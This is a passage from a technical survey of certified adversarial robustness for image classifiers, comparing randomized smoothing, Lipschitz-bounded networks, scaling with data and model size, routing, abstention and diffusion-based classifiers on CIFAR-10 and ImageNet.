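At a small ℓ∞ radius, a smoothed classifier can reach about the same certified accuracy as AD-CERT while losing far less clean accuracy. A change of 2/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, so any ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 covers it. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of Carlini and colleagues therefore certifies at least 65.5% of images at 2/255, with 91.2% clean accuracy, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1% with 79.2% clean accuracy. However, the smoothed classifier had extra training data and a much larger network.

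On ImageNet, the classifier from Carlini and colleagues has 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, so it has at least that much at the smaller radius of 36/255. At that smaller radius, it trails the best ordinary network by at most about 20 points, while LipNeXt trails by 49.8. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so the sampling error is about 3 points either way, too little to affect the comparison. On CIFAR-10, their classifier's certified accuracy at 36/255 must be between 79.3%, its certified accuracy at 0.25, and 91.2%, its clean accuracy. LipNeXt's 81.7% could therefore be slightly better or clearly worse.

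The difference in certainty matters less than it may seem. With a failure rate of at most 0.1% per image, a test set of 10,000 images should contain no more than about ten false certificates. An attacker who can resubmit a vulnerable image 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of getting a false certificate, but a stricter confidence level reduces the certified radius only slightly. Lowering the failure rate to one in a million reduces the largest radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ from 1.91 to 1.82 with the same number of votes.

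The number of runs is a more serious limitation, since a Lipschitz network needs only one. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues process 825 noisy copies per second on a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. This delay is acceptable for checking a medical scan but not for steering a car. Certifying an image with bounds and search can also take minutes, but networks certified this way need only one run to predict a label without a certified radius.

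These results are good evidence that scaling up ordinary learning can improve certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues did not change the training loss or architecture, and better general-purpose models raised both clean and certified accuracy. In the terms used at the start, they combined more data and compute with a weaker guarantee.

The improvement is smaller when the noise is heavy. At radius 3 on ImageNet, the diffusion method has a certified accuracy of 13.1%, while the best specially trained classifier in the same comparison reaches 23.4%. Better denoisers may close some of that gap, but they cannot restore detail that the noise has erased. Less noise would preserve more detail, but a larger share of the noisy copies would then have to receive the same label to certify the same radius.

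## Would more data, larger models and more compute close the gap?

If certified networks generalise poorly, more training images should help. Prach and Lampert's convolutional 1-Lipschitz network fits its training images well but certifies only 62% of CIFAR-10's test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. An ordinary network trained on the same 50,000 images labels 94% of them correctly at test time. Any shortage of data therefore affects robust learning far more than ordinary learning.

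### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that a robust classifier can take more examples to learn than an accurate one. In their task, which Prach and Lampert summarise, the inputs form Gaussian clouds, and a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. For robustness in the ℓ∞ norm, the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/\log d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Going from CIFAR-10 images to 224-pixel ImageNet images would multiply the number of examples needed by about five.

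Prach and Lampert's own theorem, "No Free Robustness", gives a much larger difference. Each input has $d-1$ large features, which are 1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. A rule $\varphi$ assigns a label of 1 or −1 to every combination of the large features, and the tiny feature repeats the label at a small scale $\delta$:

$$
y = \varphi(x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}), \qquad x_d = \delta\, y .
$$

For a training set of 50,000 examples, the proof uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. A learner can get every label right by reading the sign of the tiny feature, without knowing the rule. There is also a perfectly robust classifier that rounds each large feature to 1 or −1 and then applies the rule, so no change shorter than 1 affects it.

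But no learner can reliably find that classifier from 50,000 examples. An attacker can set the tiny feature to zero with a change of length $\delta$, which leaves only the large features. The training set covers at most 1.2% of their combinations. On the rest, any prediction is right half the time on average over all possible rules. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.6%. Each additional large feature doubles the number of examples needed.

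So even when a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, learning the robust one may be infeasible. This is a worst case, though, because nearly all the possible rules are tables with no pattern. If the label were the sign of the first large feature, a few dozen examples would probably be enough to learn the rule. Photographs have many such helpful patterns. For example, moving a cat one pixel to the left doesn't change the correct label.

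Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough if some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size $\delta$. Copying the label of the nearest training image then gives at least 99% robust accuracy at radius $\delta/2$, on average, with $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, that is about $10^{3700}$ images. The bound covers every possible distribution of images, so we can infer little from it about how many photographs a good method would need.

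### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure the effect of data on real images. Whenever they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of passes through them to keep total compute the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 points.

As training sets grew, certified accuracy on three datasets followed different parts of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, it barely rose at first because the smallest training sets gave results near chance. On CIFAR-10 it rose steadily, and on MNIST it levelled off near the top. Extra passes through the same images helped much less than extra images. After long enough training, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, although convolutions help a lot in ordinary image classification.

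At 5 points per doubling, going from 62% to 95% would take 6.6 doublings, or about 5 million images in total. Many organisations could afford to collect that many photographs, and they might not need people to label them, since an accurate ordinary network could label most correctly. But the MNIST curve suggests that the gains will shrink before certified accuracy reaches 95%.

Prach and Lampert suggest a reason for the steady gain per doubling. If a prediction depends mainly on the few most similar training images, the chance that the $n$-th image is one of them is proportional to $1/n$. The sum of these chances grows with the logarithm of $n$.

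The same reasoning shows how slowly more data brings the nearest training image closer. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimate that the data has an intrinsic dimension of about 28, meaning that these distances behave roughly as they would for points spread through a 28-dimensional space. With $n$ training images, the distance to the nearest one is then proportional to $n^{-1/28}$. Doubling the data shortens this distance by 2.4%, and halving the distance takes about 270 million times as many images. A classifier that only copied the label of the nearest training image would need at least $10^{31}$ images to bring that image within a distance of about 1. Networks can do better only by learning patterns that apply to images unlike the ones they have seen.

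### Small differences that only ordinary networks can use

Photographs contain something like the tiny feature in the theorem. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some directions and trained both kinds of network on what remained. The table gives test results in per cent, with certified accuracy at 36/255.

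| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean | 1-Lipschitz network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

With only 2% of the variance, an ordinary network still reaches 85% accuracy, while the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than guessing. Even the last 1,024 directions, which contain 0.02% of the variance, are enough for 39% accuracy. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two images are typically about 0.28 apart in those directions, so an attacker can erase the difference by moving each image by 0.14.

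The largest differences between images also predict their class poorly. Using only the first 16 directions, a 1-Lipschitz network trained without random crops and flips certified 97% of the training images but did poorly on test images. Most of the information a robust classifier can use on new images is in directions 17 to 512. Removing those directions lowers certified accuracy from 62% to 35%, while the ordinary network still has 86% accuracy.

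This supports the comparison with the theorem, but it does not show that ordinary networks depend on the smallest differences. An ordinary network that sees only the first 512 directions loses just 3 points of accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz network loses 1 point, so the two networks are still 30 points apart when neither sees the 2,560 weakest directions.

### Can generated images replace real ones?

Researchers first used generated images to improve adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on only the original training images. Adding images from these models to the training data closed much of the robustness gap with networks trained on extra real photographs. Even adding images made of Gaussian noise improved robustness.

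Generated images also help certified networks, though they add much less than 5 points per doubling of the data. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BRONet, a Lipschitz-bounded network. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, generated images raise BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, and that of LiResNet, an earlier design, from 69.8% to 78.1%. According to Prach and Lampert, the 78.1% result used one million generated images.

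Adding a million images to 50,000 multiplies the training set by 21, which is 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, LiResNet would have gained 22 points and reached 92%, which is impossible because its clean accuracy is only 86.7%. It actually gained 8.3 points, or 1.9 per doubling, about as much as 110,000 extra real images would add at the original 5 points per doubling. BRONet's gain of 7.7 points would be 1.8 per doubling if it also used a million images.

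One reason may be that generated images are too easy. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) found that networks learn to classify generated images faster than real ones. They suggest that a smaller share of hard images lets the network concentrate on a robust boundary. Training on generated images alone made their results worse. A generator trained on 50,000 photographs can also learn only a limited amount about what other cats and dogs look like. The million generated images may contain some information from outside those photographs, though, because a model trained on 940 million images filtered them.

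*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of generated images. A later version appeared as *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024). The table gives the 2023 version's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the longest training runs. LOT and GloroNet are Lipschitz-bounded networks for the ℓ2 norm, and the SortNet results are for training without dropout.

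| Network | Norm and radius | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| GloroNet, large | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first million. SortNet's 41.8% is slightly above the 40.4% given earlier as the best deterministic result at this radius. Part of its improvement in the table is due to a low baseline, since SortNet with dropout reaches 39.7% on the original images.

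Too few repetitions of each image can't explain why the gains stop. Each pass used 35,000 generated images, so LOT's 600 passes used about 21 million, counting repeats. Each image was therefore used about 21 times with the smallest set and about twice with the largest, yet the results were almost the same. Altstidl and colleagues found that a million images already removed most of the difference between clean accuracy on training and test images. With a million generated images, training for 600 passes instead of 200 still raised LOT's certified accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9%, while without them it stayed at about 64.5%.

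A larger network can make better use of generated images once they have reduced overfitting. When LipNeXt was trained with generated images, doubling its size from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.2% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%. At 108/255, certified accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

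Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it. For $n$ training examples with $d$ values each and a network with $p$ parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about

$$
L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .
$$

This holds for inputs scaled to length about 1 and ignores constant and logarithmic factors. A network with about as many parameters as examples may be able to fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant must then be at least around $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. To bring the constant down to about 1, the network needs around $nd$ parameters.

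The proof compares the chance that a smooth function fits noisy labels with the number of functions a network can represent. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that one fixed function fits $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

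The proof assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the network fits them more closely than that randomness should allow. It also assumes that the weights are not enormous and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant. Gaussian data and mixtures of Gaussian clouds have this property, but photographs may have it only approximately.

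For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 193 billion, roughly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. These numbers are probably too high, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that images vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways. Replacing $d$ with the intrinsic dimension of 28 reduces the requirement for CIFAR-10 to 1.4 million. Prach and Lampert's network without convolutions, which certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at a radius of 1, has about 75 million weights at their standard width of 3,072.

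Current networks therefore don't seem too small to fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They may be too small for ImageNet, but the formula is too rough to settle this. The formula also gives only a necessary condition for robustness, and only on the training images.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (Binghui Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the classes are well separated, a moderately large network can be robust on all its training examples. For some distributions, however, robustness on new examples requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension $d$, even if a simple linear classifier is accurate. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the required size can still grow exponentially with $k$. These exponential bounds apply to worst-case distributions, and the theorem doesn't specify the base of the exponential. With $k = 28$, a base of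 2 would require about 270 million parameters, which is feasible, but a base of 10 would require an infeasible $10^{28}$.

### What happened when LipNeXt grew

Hu and colleagues used 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 radius of 1 to measure the effect of model size. They kept LipNeXt at 32 layers and widened it in steps that each roughly doubled the number of parameters.

| Width | Parameters | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Difference (points) |
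|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 | 17.6 |
| 1,456 | about 130 million | 43.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 | 19.6 |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 | 21.7 |

Certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points with each doubling of the network's size and showed no sign of levelling off. Clean accuracy rose faster, so the model's gap between the two grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points. The distance from certified accuracy to the best ordinary accuracy is the more useful measure, and it shrank by 7.1 points. At the same rate, gaining another 20 points of certified accuracy would take about 11 doublings and a network with over 2 trillion parameters.

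Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6 points. On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1 and from 40.3% to 41.2% at 36/255.

Training on generated images may bring similar gains with a smaller model. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certifies 40.7% of ImageNet images at 36/255 when trained with generated images, compared with 37.6% without them. LipNeXt certifies slightly less than 40.7% with a billion parameters and no generated images. Because the two designs differ, this comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of size. LipNeXt's ImageNet results also don't show how much it would gain from combining generated images with a larger model.

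On CIFAR-10, which has few images, a larger network can even lower certified accuracy. The next table shows how LipNeXt's results changed when Hu and colleagues quadrupled its size and then added generated images. All figures are percentages.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
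| 256 million, generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |

Without extra images, the larger network has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, although it gains 2 points at 36/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Adding generated images more than reverses the decline. It raises certified accuracy at the largest radius by 11.6 points but clean accuracy by only 3.2, as expected if robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

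### The cost of reaching 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far adversarial training could go with more compute. They worked on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

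$$
\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .
$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ stays the same. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

Following this formula, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy after AutoAttack. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The formula predicts that accuracy after attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024.

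This prediction extrapolates beyond the measurements by a factor of about a billion. It also assumes a generator whose images match real photographs perfectly, which nobody has. $E$ is 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another, so the two roughly agree on the limit, but both formulas include a limit by design.

This compute requirement applies to one training method, and better methods could lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same compute as the previous record holder, a network with less than a third of the parameters scored about one point higher after attack. Progress since then has been slow. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best result, and the highest score on Bunzel's list is 75.3%.

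All of these figures measure resistance to attacks, without proof that the networks are robust. Adversarial training does little to make a network easy to verify, as the results for the AD-CERT teacher networks showed. A network trained with $10^{30}$ operations might withstand attacks on 90% of images yet be certified on almost none of them. The best deterministic certified accuracy at this radius is 41.8%, so certified training has much further to go, and the formula can't predict how much compute it would need.

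### When the attack fools people too

The predicted limit could come from the images rather than the networks. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their team, who labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the limit the formula predicts.

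The attacks made some images look like another class. In one example, people no longer saw the horse shown in the original picture. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 images as invalid because at most one of the four participants had labelled them correctly, and none with high confidence. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy after attack from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

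The study is small, and the 90.5% doesn't measure human robustness. The attacks targeted the network, so attacks designed to fool people could lower their score further. But the attacks didn't cause all of the human error. People scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions of the same images, but still got about 11% of them wrong. The attacks therefore account for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points of human error on the whole test set, and blurry or ambiguous originals account for the rest.

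Even so, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 may be slightly too large for the demanding version of the question, because people no longer recognise every altered image. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 54 levels apart, but an attack only has to make a horse unrecognisable, not turn it into another image from the dataset. On these figures, a perfect score at 8/255 might be closer to 93% than to 100%. The best certified accuracy would still be more than 50 points below what people can do.

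### Can robust learning be too hard to compute?

A learner can have enough data and still be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a constructed task. A simple linear classifier is accurate on the task, and relatively few examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm of a broad type can find one.

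As a simpler example, suppose each input has 100 large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the features in a secret subset. A tiny extra feature repeats the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but an attacker can erase that feature. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and each example rules out about half of those remaining, so slightly more than 100 examples are enough in principle to identify the right one.

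However, the data doesn't help a learner that improves a guess step by step, because every wrong subset predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, whether it differs from the secret subset by one feature or fifty. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a guess is getting closer, and the learner may have to try an enormous number of subsets.

The examples in the task with the secret subset contain enough information to identify the rule, but that information is hard to extract. Prach and Lampert's theorem instead describes a shortage of information, because it allows every possible rule for 22 features. There are $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$ such rules, so identifying the right one takes millions of examples.

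The proof by Bubeck and colleagues covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Ordinary training roughly fits this definition because it follows the average slope of a loss. Other algorithms can sometimes avoid the barrier. When the labels have no noise, for example, an algorithm can find the secret subset almost instantly by treating the examples as a system of linear equations.

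The theorem also concerns a task chosen to be hard. A rule that is only partly correct about the secret subset does no better than a guess, so training would show no progress until it found the whole answer. But on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, certified accuracy has improved gradually with more images and wider networks, so ordinary training can at least partly learn robust features there.

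## Which changes to the learning method might narrow the gap?

Doubling the number of training images or the width of the network raises certified accuracy by only a few points, so researchers have also changed how systems learn, how they make predictions and what they guarantee. The smallest changes combine existing networks without altering their training.

### Sending each image to one of two networks

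Someone who has both an accurate network and a certified one can use each where it works best. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, proposed a design called ACE, in which a selector $S$ outputs 1 for images that the certified network can probably certify and 0 for the rest:

$$
F(x) = S(x)\,F_{\text{certified}}(x) + (1 - S(x))\,F_{\text{accurate}}(x).
$$

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, ACE reached 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy. AD-CERT, which uses a single network, reached 79.2% and 65.1%. ACE's clean accuracy was about 11 points higher, but its certified accuracy was about 38 points lower.

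The selector needs its own certificate. Suppose the certified network labels a cat correctly everywhere within its certified radius, but the selector switches to the accurate network for one altered version of the image within that radius. The system then returns the accurate network's answer, which has no certificate. The system's certified radius is therefore the smaller of the selector's radius and the certified network's.

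*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, ACES, built with randomized smoothing. Its selector measures the entropy of the certified network's output, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability, and keeps the image on the certified route if the entropy is at most a threshold $\theta$. ACES processes noisy copies of the image and takes a vote on both the route and the label. If 84% of the copies are labeled "cat" at $\sigma = 0.5$, the label has a radius of 0.5. If only 60% take the certified route, the route has a radius of 0.13, and so does the whole system. When the vote on the route is too close to call, ACES returns the networks' label if they agree and declines to answer if they disagree.

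The table shows the ImageNet results in per cent. The certified network is a smoothed ResNet-50, and the accurate one is an EfficientNet-B7. The last column gives the share of images whose routing to the certified network is itself certified at radius 1.

| Threshold θ | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified route at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate network only) | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
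| 0.1 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 100.0 |

Reducing the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1 by 3.0 points. Reducing it further to 0.1 raises clean accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers certified accuracy by 11.0. The first step reduces certified accuracy only slightly because entropy predicts well which images the network can certify. At $\theta = 0.1$, the system certifies the correct label for 89% of the images with a certified route.

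Routing recovers lost clean accuracy, but it cannot raise certified accuracy above that of the certified network, because every certificate depends on that network's proof. It can also make the system easier to attack, because the certified network resists attacks on some images that it cannot certify. Those images lose this protection if the selector sends them to the accurate network.

A better certified network can help more than routing. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues has 77.1% clean accuracy and 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1, beating ACES at $\theta = 0.2$ on both measures. The two ideas could also be combined, with a selector routing images between that classifier and an even more accurate one.

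A system can also blend the two networks by averaging their class probabilities. Suppose the certified network has weight $\alpha$ and its top class leads by at least $g$ throughout the radius. The accurate network can reduce the averaged lead by at most $1-\alpha$, so the label is safe if $\alpha g > 1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the certified network needs a lead of more than 0.25. When its lead is smaller, the accurate network can change the label, which may correct a mistake. Blending needs no separate selector, but this proof can't certify any image that the certified network doesn't.

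### Refusing to answer

A system that may decline to answer can turn wrong answers into refusals, and its accuracy then depends on how one counts the refusals. LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters. Suppose the network follows the rule that Mangal and colleagues describe and answers only when its certified radius is at least the attacker's budget, here 36/255. Its published accuracies then answer three different questions:

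- On 92.7% of images, the attacker can never obtain a wrong answer. These are the images that the network labels correctly when nobody has altered them. An altered version either passes the check with the same label or is refused.
- On 81.7% of images, the system answers correctly when there is no attack. The other correct predictions have too small a radius, so the system withholds them.
- On at least 68.6% of images, the system answers correctly whatever the attacker does. This is the certified accuracy at 72/255. Moving an image by 36/255 reduces its certified radius by at most that amount, so an image that starts with twice the required radius still passes.

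The gap within the model disappears if refusals are harmless, because the network then keeps its full clean accuracy under attack. But if every refusal counts as a failure, the guaranteed accuracy is only 68.6%, lower than the ordinary certified accuracy of 81.7%. Refusals also remove 11 percentage points of correct answers on unaltered images.

Abstention helps only where a refusal does less harm than a mistake. A radiologist can look at a scan that the system declines to label, but a car in traffic cannot wait for a person to check an image. A system that refuses every image is never wrong, so anyone who reports accuracy with abstention also needs to report the share of images that the system answers. Abstention does not change the network or the quality of its proofs.

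### Adapting the noise to each image

Randomized smoothing normally uses the same noise level $\sigma$ for every image, which is too high for some and too low for others. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image could help, but Horváth and colleagues warn that such methods have often been statistically unsound.

The usual proof compares the votes for an image and its altered version under the same noise. If $\sigma$ depends on the image, an attacker who alters the image can also change the noise, so the original votes provide little information about the new ones.

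Even a small change in $\sigma$ is a problem in high dimensions. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has an average length of 27.7 and a standard deviation of only 0.35. At $\sigma = 0.525$, the average length is 29.1, which is four standard deviations greater. A base classifier could therefore label nearly all noisy copies "cat" at the lower noise level and "dog" at the higher one, based only on their distance from the original image. On a 224×224 ImageNet image, a 1% change in $\sigma$ is enough to make this possible.

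For its certificate to be sound with any base classifier, a method must therefore keep $\sigma$ almost constant around each image or certify the choice of $\sigma$, as ACES certifies its route. A certified selector that chooses between a few noise levels would meet this requirement, but it would need a second vote.

### Classifying with a generative model

An ordinary classifier learns what separates one class from another. A diffusion classifier instead learns what images of each class look like. It adds noise to the image, tells a diffusion model that the picture shows a cat, and measures how closely the model's denoised picture matches the original. It repeats this for every class and many noise levels, then picks the class with the lowest total error. The score for class $y$ is

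$$
-\sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\| h(x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\, \sigma_t,\, y) - x \big\|^2 ,
$$

where $h$ is the denoised picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $w_t$ is the weight of noise level $\sigma_t$. Up to a constant, this score is based on a lower bound on the logarithm of the image's probability given the class. Since the model learns to reconstruct images instead of separating labels, the method comes closer to a new learning principle than most work on certification.

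Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that a diffusion classifier has a small Lipschitz constant without any special layers. Its score averages over Gaussian noise, and the denoised pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so a small change to the image can shift the average only slightly. The bound doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

The certified radii are small, however. Even if the classifier gives its label a probability of 1, the radius cannot exceed 0.39, and the average in the tests was 0.156, slightly more than 36/255. The certificate assumes that the probabilities change at the steepest possible rate all the way to the altered image, which is usually too pessimistic.

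For larger radii, Chen and colleagues added randomized smoothing, which requires a base classifier that can classify noisy images. When they denoised each noisy copy and then applied the diffusion classifier, they certified 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. They did better by deriving a score for the noisy image itself. Their best version certifies 82.2% at radius 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy.

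The best CIFAR-10 classifier of Carlini and colleagues has the same clean accuracy as the diffusion classifier but certifies only 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, even though it had extra training data and the diffusion classifier had none. The diffusion classifier's improvement comes from fewer broken or unproved predictions. Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images, so chance could explain the difference at 0.25 but is less likely to explain the one at 0.5.

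It also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, one certificate takes 100 million runs of the diffusion model, and the paper gives a figure ten times higher. Carlini and colleagues measured 825 runs per second for their own denoiser and classifier. At that speed, 100 million runs would take about 34 hours. Using 100 noise levels instead of 1,000 cuts the work tenfold and lowers certified accuracy at 0.25 from 82.2% to 80.7%.

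Chen and colleagues found two more ways to save computation. Their method compares all classes on the same noisy copies, so random differences between copies no longer distort the comparison. It also eliminates unlikely classes in a quick first pass. These changes made it possible to test ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though only with images reduced to 64 pixels on a side. The method had 43.5% clean accuracy and certified 32.8% of images at radius 1, while the best earlier method in the comparison certified 18.6%. Even the version with less noise had only 54.4% clean accuracy, so most of the gap between certified accuracy on ImageNet and the best ordinary network's clean accuracy still comes from lost clean accuracy.

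### Certificates in a pretrained latent space

Large pretrained encoders turn an image into a list of numbers, its latent representation, in which images of the same class tend to lie close together. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used this structure to compute certificates. It started with FARE-4, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks, and trained extra layers on top to make each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud in 128 dimensions.

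Their classifier fits a centre $\mu_i$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ and a frequency $\pi_i$ to each class, and assigns a latent point $z$ to the class with the highest score:

$$
s_i(z) = -(z-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i) - \log\det\Sigma_i + 2\log\pi_i .
$$

The first term measures the distance to the cloud's centre relative to the cloud's shape. A formula combines the two highest scores with the shapes of the clouds to give a radius within which the latent point's label cannot change. When two clouds have the same shape, the boundary between them is flat and the radius is the exact distance to it.

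An attacker changes the image, though, not the latent point, so the image's certified radius is the latent radius divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near that image. If the latent point is 5 away from the boundary and the encoder stretches changes by at most a factor of 10, the image has a certified radius of 0.5.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 84.5% certified at radius 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. Their result at 0.5 is 7.5 points higher than Chen and colleagues'. On ImageNet, the method reaches 45.7% at radius 1, compared with 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues and 67.0% for DensePure, another method that uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

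These figures aren't certified accuracies in the sense used so far, because the encoder's Lipschitz constant is only an estimate. The paper uses CLEVER, a statistical method that samples slopes near the image and extrapolates to the steepest one. The samples can miss a narrow region where the encoder is much steeper. If the true constant is 20 and the estimate is 10, the reported radius is twice as large as the proof justifies. The printed theorem is also wrong to apply the constant to only part of the denominator, since the proof applies it to the whole denominator.

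The Gaussian assumption matters less than the paper's title suggests. The formula for the latent radius depends only on the scores, so it holds wherever the encoder places the images. A theorem about the whole distribution does use the assumption. If the true latent distribution differs from the fitted one by a KL divergence of at most $\kappa$, certified accuracy falls by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 could therefore lower certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

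The paper doesn't measure $\kappa$. It applies a normality test, which every class passed. The test found no clear asymmetry or unusual tails, but this doesn't limit the divergence. If each of the 128 dimensions independently contributed only 0.001, the permitted loss would be 25 points. Anyone with a valid bound on the encoder could avoid this problem by counting the certified images in a test set, which requires no assumptions about the distribution.

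The method's guarantee therefore holds only if the estimated Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the true one. Replacing the estimate with a proven bound would make the guarantee sound, but proven bounds for ordinary encoders are usually far too large to be useful. Building the encoder from Lipschitz-bounded layers would give a usable bound, but it would also bring back the loss of accuracy that such layers cause.

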